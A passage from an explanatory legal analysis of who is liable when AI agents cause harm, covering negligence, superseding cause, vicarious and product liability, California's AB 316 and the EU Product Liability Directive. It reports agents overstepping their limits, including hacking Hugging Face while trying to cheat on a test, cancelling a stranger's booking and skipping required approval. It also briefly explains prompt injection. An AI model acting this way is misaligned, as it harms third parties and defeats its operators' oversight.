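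Yao describes two warnings that had already appeared in the news. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent running on a setup like OpenClaw had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. In March, *The New York Times* reported on a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

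These reports made it foreseeable that an agent might go beyond its instructions and that strangers might be harmed. They are weaker evidence that an agent would interfere with another customer's booking. When claimants use earlier accidents to prove that a defendant had notice of a danger, American courts usually require those accidents to be substantially similar to the one at issue. Neither report described an agent getting past a website's rules, so Bird could reasonably argue that he had no notice.

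Someone who did the same thing today would have a much weaker argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because the gym case, the ASD's advice and Aikido's re-creation are now public. A private person might still say they had missed all this, but a business that runs agents for its customers could not easily say so, because English courts have long expected employers to keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge about the dangers of their work.

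The Hugging Face incident is very good evidence that other laboratories could foresee this kind of harm, but it is less useful against private operators, since few of them run hundreds of hacking agents with the safeguards off. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* reports that a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's own test infrastructure while looking for answers to an impossible benchmark. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its own models. No laboratory could now credibly claim that it had no reason to expect a model to do this.

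An operator who knows about a risk can still use agents, but under Hand's formula must take precautions whose burden is smaller than the expected harm. For an agent that books gym classes, one obvious precaution is an approval step before any action that affects another person or can't be undone.

### When the loss is only financial

Negligence law doesn't cover every foreseeable harm. The main exception is purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to a person or damage to property.

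In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a factory's owners recovered only some of their foreseeable losses after contractors carelessly cut a power cable and work had to stop. The court awarded them £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit they would have made on it. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 of profit they lost on four more batches that they couldn't process during the power cut, though that loss was just as foreseeable.

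California, where OpenAI is based, takes a similar approach. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The state's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses.

According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the UK taskforce's draft statement described the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The claimant does have to prove the same elements in both cases. But if a claimant with a purely financial loss can't establish a duty of care, the court never considers whether that kind of harm was foreseeable.

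Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and pay for outside investigators. It could try to recover some of these costs by arguing that altering the software on its servers damaged its property, but it is unclear how far courts would accept this when the hardware still works. The copying of its source code is harder to treat as property damage, because Hugging Face still has the original.

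The gym member would have the same difficulty, though Australian law is slightly more flexible. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied infected seed potatoes to one farm, and neighbouring growers lost access to an export market though their own crops were healthy. The High Court allowed the growers to recover their losses because the company could have known who was at risk and the growers had no way to protect themselves. A person on a gym's waitlist is similarly vulnerable, but has lost almost nothing that a court could value in money.

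According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Hugging Face's chief executive has said the company won't take legal action, so no court is likely to decide these points in a claim between the two companies. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. If a state sued under a statute instead of in negligence, the limits on economic loss would generally not bar the claim, and the documents could show who at OpenAI knew what before 8 July.

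## Deciding whether a later act relieves an earlier party

A defendant who carelessly caused foreseeable harm can still try to blame a later act or event. An intervening cause is an act or event that follows the defendant's carelessness and helps produce the harm. If it relieves the defendant of liability, it is a superseding cause, which English lawyers also call a *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act").

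When an agent causes harm by a route it found itself, its operator or developer can argue that the agent's choice was the superseding cause. They can make the same argument about other people, such as a programmer who left out a security check or an outsider who tricked the agent.

### The American tests

The older American approach comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 442 lists six things for a court to consider:

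- whether the later event caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness threatened
- whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight
- whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant had created
- whether it was due to something a third person did or failed to do
- whether that person wronged the claimant and is liable for it
- how blameworthy that person was

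The section gives no weights to its factors, so two judges can easily apply it to the same facts and disagree. That happened in the Texas Supreme Court's *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc.* (2006), where a concurring judge called the factors "broad and rather amorphous".

The sections that follow are more specific. Under section 443, a normal consequence of the situation the defendant created is not a superseding cause. Sections 444 to 446 cover people's reactions to the danger, such as trying to escape it. Under section 447, a third person's carelessness generally supersedes only if it was extraordinary. Section 448 is more favourable to defendants, because a third person's crime or deliberate wrong supersedes unless the defendant should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity to commit it. But under section 449, the defendant stays liable, even for a crime, if the likelihood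 of that act was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

Deliberate acts used to matter even more. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway carelessly derailed a tank car, petrol ran into a street, and a man struck a match. The railway could be liable for the explosion if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to set the petrol alight.

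Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) drops the list and applies the risk test, even when another act or a natural event also helped to cause the harm. Kowert's main illustration is *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980). A contractor had not properly protected a roadside worksite. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed into the site and knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the contractor was liable. A barrier would have been meant to keep cars out of the site, so the driver's fault did not automatically excuse the contractor.

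Kowert concludes that courts now mostly treat superseding cause as an ordinary question of foreseeability, though some still give crimes extra weight.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

English criminal law gives much more importance to human choice. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first.

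In the leading example, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because Bosque was an informed adult who had chosen to inject himself. The judges quoted the scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that urging people to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. The main passages of the judgment appear in *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a criminal law blog.

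Civil courts are more willing than criminal courts to hold an earlier party liable for harm that follows from someone else's choice. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and went to bed instead of guarding them. Seven escaped, took a yacht and ran it into another one. All had criminal records, and five had escaped from custody before. The House of Lords held, on assumed facts, that the officers could owe the second yacht's owners a duty of care. Lord Reid stressed that the officers would be liable for their own carelessness, knowing what it would probably lead to, and not for the escapees' acts.

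Lord Reid also applied a stricter test to human acts than to physical events. If only physical events come between the carelessness and the damage, the damage only has to be of a foreseeable kind. But a human act in between breaks the connection unless it was "very likely to happen". He gave the example of a lottery, where anyone who buys a ticket can foresee winning but nobody would call it likely.

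Under this test, much would depend on whether a court treated an agent as a person or a machine. The 20 per cent rate in Aikido's re-creation of the gym case is easily high enough to make a harm foreseeable but not "very likely", so Bird would be better off if the court treated his agent as a person.

Later judges have been unhappy with Lord Reid's wording. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council broke a water main and damaged a house, which stood empty and was then wrecked by squatters. The Court of Appeal agreed that the council was not liable for what the squatters did, but its three judges gave different reasons.

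### Whether an agent's choice can supersede

Kowert credits Matthew Scherer with the idea that an AI system might relieve its developer of liability. Scherer suggested in 2016 that a learning system's experiences could make its behaviour so unpredictable that a court would treat those experiences as a superseding cause.

The argument is stronger now that agents choose between methods. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent designs a team of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang think the agent's independence shields the user and the developer, because it makes it harder to see how the general request led to the specific copying.

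In the Hugging Face transcripts, some of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside their task, considered stopping, and went ahead. If a human contractor had written those notes, most people would call the decision deliberate and informed. The wording of some legal tests also seems to fit the agents' conduct. New Jersey Courts' *Proximate Cause* (1999), a model jury instruction, defines an intervening cause as "the act of an independent agency".

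The usual reply is that an agent is not a legal person, which is a good argument against applying Hart and Honoré's principle. The judges in *Kennedy* said that the criminal law generally assumes that informed adults of sound mind have free will, with exceptions for children, vulnerable people, and anyone acting under duress or deception. No court has extended this assumption to software. A further, practical objection is that a claimant can usually sue a human whose act supersedes, but might have nobody left to sue if an agent's act did.

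However, a superseding cause doesn't have to be a person's act. An extraordinary storm can be one. An agent's act doesn't get the special treatment that courts give to free human choices, but it could still supersede if it was extraordinary enough. The last three of section 442's factors concern third persons, so they don't apply to an agent. The first three are whether the harm was different in kind, extraordinary, and independent of the situation the defendant created.

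An agent will nearly always fail the test of independence, because it acts on the operator's task, after the operator started it, using access the operator gave it or failed to deny it. It also differs greatly from Hart and Honoré's second person, who exploits the first person's situation for their own purposes.

The strongest objection is that the agent's choice is the risk the operator introduced. People use agents so that they don't have to specify each step, and they limit an agent's access because it may choose a harmful step. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's comparison to a zoo that lets a tiger escape, which cannot then argue that the tiger was the superseding cause of the mauling. OpenAI built its sandbox to keep agents off other people's networks, so if it was careless about the sandbox, it can't use the agents' decision to leave as a defense.

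*Dorset Yacht* supports the same conclusion. The escapees were human beings who made their own choices, and those choices still did not relieve the officers of responsibility. It would be odd if a program's choices relieved the company running it.

An agent's recognition of a limit before crossing it also does little to relieve the operator of responsibility, though it may show that the agent behaved worse than one that misunderstood its task. An operator guards against an agent breaking rules as well as misreading them, and an agent that breaks a rule it has just written down shows why a barrier is needed.

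This leaves very little room for an agent's own act to count as a superseding cause. The best candidate is an act far removed from any risk the operator should have considered, such as the email assistant breaking into a hospital's computers. But the risk test already excludes that harm, so the operator doesn't need the superseding cause doctrine to avoid responsibility for it.

Kowert expects intervening causes to reduce a developer's share of the damages instead of removing liability. Damages can be split this way when the other cause is a person or a company, but an agent can't pay a share. The doctrine therefore doesn't distinguish instructed harm from initiated harm. An operator who carelessly releases an agent stays liable in both cases, if the harm was within the risk that made the release careless.

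### Missing checks, exposed credentials and weak security

Many of the human failings in these cases came before the defendant acted. The gym's booking server already lacked a check on cancellations when Bird typed his instructions. An intervening cause has to operate after the defendant's carelessness, so this flaw can't supersede Bird's carelessness. It was a condition that his agent found and used. If both Bird and the booking company were careless, the question is how to divide the loss between them.

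The booking company could make the reverse argument that the agent's act superseded the company's own mistake. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole a bracelet. The decorator was liable even though the thief acted freely and deliberately, because the purpose of locking the door was to prevent theft. An ownership check is likewise meant to prevent interference with what belongs to someone else.

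A House of Lords pollution case is also similar. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* describes how a company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, an unknown person opened the tap, and the oil ran into a river. The judges held that the company had caused the pollution because the intruder's act was normal rather than extraordinary. The case is weaker authority here than *Stansbie* because the judges in *Kennedy* confined it to the statute involved.

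In the Hugging Face incident, an agent found valid credentials that somebody had left exposed online, like an unlocked door. That person may have been careless, and section 449 would stop them from using the theft as a defense if theft was the obvious danger. But their mistake would not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Its agents had already used exposed credentials in May, and such credentials are common online, so finding some was a fairly normal result of letting hacking agents out.

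OpenAI could also blame Hugging Face's security, since the agents ran commands on its servers by uploading a specially made dataset. But a victim's carelessness usually reduces damages rather than eliminating them. Any carelessness by Hugging Face is also quite different from Bosque's choice in *Kennedy*, because Bosque knew what he was injecting, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to be attacked.

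A victim's later conduct can matter more. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), a man whose leg sometimes gave way after an accident at work went down a steep staircase that had no handrail, without waiting for help, and was hurt again. The House of Lords held that his employers were not liable for the second injury. A company that found intruders in its systems and left them there for a month might lose its claim for that month's damage. Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after the first one ran commands on a production server, so this argument would not help OpenAI.

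The argument is more promising for a developer whose customer has taken over a known danger. Kowert describes *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002), in which a farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor. The township found out and put the sign back badly, and somebody crashed there a month later. The court held that the township's poor repair relieved the farmer. If a developer warns a business that the developer's model sometimes takes risky actions without asking, and the business removes the approval step anyway, the developer could argue that the business had taken over the danger. That argument would be harder to make about Bird, who had probably never read Anthropic's system card.

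### Someone who manipulates the agent

An outsider who tricks an agent is the best candidate for a superseding cause. The common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them on reading them. For example, a gym member could hide a line in a public comment telling any agent that reads it to cancel the first reservation on the list.

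This attacker is a person who acts deliberately and knows what the instruction is for. If Bird's agent obeyed, the harm would be neither operator-instructed nor agent-initiated, because an outsider would have chosen the act. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the attacker's choice would break the connection between Bird's choice and the harm. A claimant could also sue the attacker, if anyone could find them.

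In a civil case, whether the attack relieves Bird of liability would depend on what he should have expected. Section 448 relieves him unless he should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity, and Lord Reid's test relieves him unless the attack was very likely. Bird would have a good defence under either test, since people rarely attack gym waitlists.

A company would find this harder. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2025 list of risks in applications built on language models, and any security team should know about it. If a company lets an agent read emails from strangers and also make payments, one of the main reasons to require approval is that a stranger might send the agent an instruction. Under section 449 or section 34, the company would then remain liable despite the attacker's crime. It would have a stronger defense if the attacker had used a new method that got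 past sensible precautions, but then the company probably wasn't careless.

Messages between agents don't fit this pattern unless a person directed them. The agent that posted "GO" on the board before the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

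The bill's supporters were mostly trying to settle the issue before the courts did. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, links the bill to the doctrine of intervening causes and notes that nobody had yet tested an autonomy defence in court. A letter from one of the bill's sponsors at the University of San Diego (2025) mentions a Canadian attempt to blame an AI for false promises to customers. This is presumably the 2024 Air Canada case, in which the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion.

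The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The defendant can also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The preserved defences address most of this objection, and the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. In the legislature's example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software and a self-driving car accelerates into a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by showing flaws in the design or testing, regardless of what the AI "decided".

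The statute's wording still leaves a problem when an operator argues that the agent's choice was unforeseeable and therefore a superseding cause. The operator is offering evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows, but also claiming that the AI caused the harm, which the statute bars.

One way to decide which defences a company can raise is to ask whether they would make sense for an ordinary machine. If its boiler leaks gas, a company can argue that nobody could have known it would, but not that the boiler chose to. By this test, OpenAI could argue that its repaired controls looked adequate on 7 July, that better monitoring would have changed nothing, or that a break-in at another company was an unforeseeable kind of harm. It could not argue that it isn't liable because the agents themselves decided to attack Hugging Face.

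The bar doesn't affect defences based on human acts. California treats a third party's superseding conduct as an affirmative defence, and Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* gives the standard jury instruction. The defendant must prove that the conduct came later, that it was a highly unusual response to the situation, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it caused a different kind of harm from the one to be expected. A company whose agent was compromised by a prompt injection could still try to use this defence for the attacker's conduct. It shouldn't be able to use it for the agent's conduct, or to have a jury assign the agent a percentage of the fault as an "entity", since that would restore the barred defence in another form.

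The statute also has a gap, because it covers only those who developed, modified or used the agent, and a booking company that merely ran a vulnerable server did none of these. If a case like Bird's arose in California, the statute would stop Bird and Anthropic from blaming the agent but, read literally, would not stop the booking company from doing so. The ordinary rules probably would, for the reason given in *Stansbie*.

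No court appears to have published a ruling on section 1714.46, though trial courts may have made orders that are hard to find. Baker Botts, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks the autonomy defence was "always legally questionable" and that courts would probably have rejected it even without the statute. If so, the statute changes little for judges, though it may matter more to what lawyers can say in front of a jury.

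### How ordinary people assign causes

American juries usually decide whether a later act was a superseding cause, so it helps to know how people without legal training see these cases. The same intuitions may influence judges. Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021) discusses a case in which a court held that a shop owner's "active force" had not yet "come to rest", even though several months had passed and four other people had intervened. Knobe and Shapiro doubt that the court could have reasoned from such an obscure test.

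*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. (For the second, the paper lists 159 people recruited but 162 analysed.) Participants read a short story in which someone uses a widely available AI system and hundreds of bank accounts are hacked. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

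In the first experiment, a man named Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI 80 for causation and Brown 42. They also blamed the AI more, 78 to 45.

The second experiment varied how much Brown specified, and the third swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the task to a human. These are the average ratings for causation:

| Who instructed whom | What the instruction contained | Instructor | Hacker |
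| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human instructed AI | Goal and method | 82 | 62 |
| Human instructed AI | Goal only | 51 | 80 |
| AI instructed human | Goal and method | 56 | 84 |
| AI instructed human | Goal only | 27 | 93 |

Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hacking, but saw the AI as the main cause when he named only the goal. The ratings barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well as the method (78 for the AI and 48 for Brown). They seem to have depended on who chose the harmful method, which is the distinction between operator-instructed and agent-initiated harm.

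The legal tests don't make that distinction, so people's judgements differ from the law here. The but-for test gives the same result for both of Brown's requests, but participants rated the losses as less likely to have happened without him when he had ordered the hacking (24) than when he had not (41).

They followed something like Hart and Honoré's principle, but applied it to the AI too. The instructor's rating fell to 27 when a human chose to hack, but only to 51 when an AI made the same choice. So the AI's choice counted for less than a person's, but for much more than the law would allow.

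Participants' views of developers were closer to the law. In the fourth experiment, the developer had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated a developer that skipped the tests about as causal as the AI that did the hacking, although the developer was further from the harm. This is roughly what we would expect under the risk test. But adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of Brown, especially when he had given only the goal. Legally, a second careless defendant may reduce the first one's share of liability but doesn't stop the first from being a cause.

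These results don't show what a jury would do, because jurors hear evidence from both sides, get instructions on the law, and discuss the case with one another. Participants also read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which is how a defendant would describe it. In the first two experiments, when Brown gave only the goal, he had done nothing clearly careless, so a court might well find him not liable too, but on the ground that he breached no duty.

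The fifth experiment should worry claimants most. It split the AI in the story into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When Brown gave only the goal, his causation rating was 25, about half his rating for the same request in the single-AI version. Bird's assistant had the same structure, with Claude as the model and OpenClaw as the harness, so a defence lawyer could gain a lot just by describing the two parts to the jury separately.

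## Applying liability rules that do not require fault

A negligence claim fails if everyone involved took reasonable care, however much the victim lost. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how this could happen. Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask her before any high-impact step. The cloud server holding her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the cloud company's systems to get them. Other customers' files become public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that it should ask Alice, but it assumed that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

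The lawyers who discussed this case for the agency thought it possible that nobody had been careless, in which case the victims would get nothing. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness or intent, would move the loss to someone else.

### Vicarious liability

An employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits as part of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee with care. In the United States, the usual test of whether an act was part of the job, or "within the scope of employment," is section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. An employee acts within that scope when doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An act is outside it if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer in any way.

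English judges had drawn a similar line long before. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian, and the driver may have gone out of his way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the driver's master would be liable if the driver had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own".

An employer can't put an act outside the scope of employment just by forbidding it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it. His employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because the driver was trying to win passengers for it.

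The employer isn't liable if the employee pursues a private aim. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which the supermarket had given him for his work. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against it.

If courts applied these rules to agents, most unforeseen routes would fall within the scope. Bird's agent cancelled the stranger's reservation to get Bird a better place, much as the bus driver blocked his rival to get the company more passengers. The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which did not benefit OpenAI. But they were still working on the task it had assigned, so a court would probably not call the attack a frolic. A better candidate for a frolic is the agent mentioned in a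 footnote in the IMDA paper, which began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Vicarious liability depends on whether the act was part of the work. It makes little difference whether the operator ordered the harm or the agent initiated it, since the bus company was held liable for an act it had forbidden.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the law professor Anat Lior proposed that courts treat an AI system as an agent and hold the people behind it liable for its acts, as an employer is for an employee's. Lior thought this comparison suited AI better than comparisons with products or animals.

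Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it makes an employer pay for a tort, meaning a civil wrong, that an employee has committed. Software owes nobody a duty and can't commit a tort, so the operator has nothing to be vicariously liable for. A court could instead ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. Some test like this is necessary because an agent also causes a loss when it gets its user the last place in a class by being quicker than everyone else, and nobody should have to pay for that.

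It is also unclear who the employer would be. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirers told the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the authority liable, even though the hire contract called the driver the hirers' employee. On this reasoning, Anthropic might resemble the employer more than Bird does, since Bird chose the task and Anthropic's training shaped how the agent did it. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

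An operator could also compare the agent to an independent contractor, such as a plumber. Customers tell a plumber what result they want and generally aren't liable if the plumber works carelessly. Courts have a good reason to reject this argument, because it would be strongest for the operators who gave the vaguest instructions.

### Product liability in the United States

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability recognises several kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings.

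Most harmful AI outputs result from training rather than a faulty part. According to Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, courts usually treat such outputs as design defects. The claimant then has to prove that a safer version was reasonably possible, which is much the same as what negligence requires. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data that leads to inadequate performance as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. This could help someone injured by an agent whose developer had mislabelled its training data. It would help less in the gym case, where nobody has identified a problem with the data.

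A claimant in the gym case would do better to challenge the design of the harness, which lacked an approval step. Adding one would count as a reasonable alternative design, because Bird didn't need a place on the waitlist within seconds. To show that the model itself was defective, the claimant could point to newer models that refuse more often, but would have to prove that Anthropic could reasonably have built such a model by the time it released Opus 4.6.

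Warnings do little to protect people who don't use the system. Bird could have read Anthropic's system card and accepted the risk, but the person at the front of the queue had no such choice. Herbosch adds that the complexity of many AI systems makes it hard to convey their risks fully.

Product liability may not apply. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her bring product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. Product liability also covers only businesses that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had not released the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Like negligence, product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss.

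Under these rules, the victim has a better claim against the developer if the agent, rather than the user, chose the harmful act. If Bird had ordered the cancellation, Anthropic could argue that its product had done what the user wanted. But if the agent chose to cancel the reservation, its choice is evidence that the product was unsafe.

### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. AI providers count as manufacturers, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand.

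Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. That might exempt the OpenClaw project, but a company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be liable for defects in it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to one of the Directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, a manufacturer whose product has the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any resulting harm.

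The recital addresses unforeseen routes more directly than any other rule here. However, a recital can't create liability by itself, so the claimant still has to prove a defect. The passage also follows a sentence about learning after sale, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that finds a new route without having learned anything since its release.

A developer might also use the development risk defence, which applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. What the developer itself knew makes no difference. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the previous Directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but at first could not tell which bags. The judge rejected the defence, holding that it was unavailable once the general risk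 was known. A developer who knows that its agents sometimes take harmful routes, but can't tell which runs will do so, is in much the same position.

Much of the Directive concerns proof. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile documents to comply. In a case about an agent, the claimant could ask for transcripts, safety tests and system logs.

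The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes a stranger's files while booking a restaurant might qualify, but a bad decision in a complicated task probably wouldn't.

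If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Neither victim in the two main cases could use these rules. Only human beings can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. They can recover for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they didn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they didn't use for work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, so neither the gym member nor the identity theft victims in Alice's case have a claim. But if an agent wiped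 a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could recover the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Directive wouldn't change that, because it excludes financial loss.

A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so Anthropic couldn't reduce what it owed an injured stranger by blaming Bird's prompt. But if someone explicitly ordered the agent to do something illegal, the developer could argue that its product was not defective, because the Directive describes reasonably foreseeable use partly in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

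A manufacturer is exempt if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Victims of a laboratory's tests on an unreleased model would therefore often have no claim. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents, some of them during testing, have intensified the debate over a separate liability law. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

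*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal for EU AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens want a new law, and one Green member wants it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

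### When and where the Directive applies

A directive takes effect through national laws, which EU members had to pass by 9 December 2026. This was the position in several countries in early December, based on the latest information available for each.

| Country | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Croatia | Parliament adopted the law in June, to take effect on 9 December. |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law in June, to take effect on 9 December. |
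| Germany | The Bundestag passed the law in October, to take effect on 9 December. |
| Austria | The justice ministry published a draft in October, but no bill had reached parliament by late November. |
| Bulgaria | The government had published a draft but not sent it to parliament by 27 November. |
| France | The government had not published a draft by September. |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress when lawyers last checked, in about the summer. |

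The entries for Croatia, Austria and Bulgaria come from Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, and those for Lithuania and France from the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026). *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a German press release, announced the Bundestag's vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) gives the starting date. The last row comes from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

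Delay matters because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994) that individuals can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. If Spain transposes the directive late, a victim there would have to ask the court to interpret existing Spanish law broadly, or sue the Spanish state. National laws may also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences between the published drafts on the development risk defence, non-material damage and disclosure.

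Under the Directive, the new rules cover products placed on the market "after" 9 December and the old rules cover those placed "before that date", so neither literally covers a product launched on 9 December. Croatia's law avoids the gap by including that day.

It is harder to determine when a constantly changing online service is "placed on the market". Opus 4.6 was available months before the deadline, so the old rules would apply to it. But if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the Directive treats the result as a new product. Developers and claimants will probably argue about which updates are substantial enough.

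Great Britain still applies the older rules of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't mention software. Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive by the same deadline as EU member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

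- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results.

In Tech Policy Press, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI qualifies for strict liability. Models are becoming better at hacking and guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what a careful laboratory would have done.

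Porcaro accepts that the argument may fail, because courts have traditionally applied this rule to injuries and property damage rather than financial loss and data theft. That is a serious problem for a claim like Hugging Face's.

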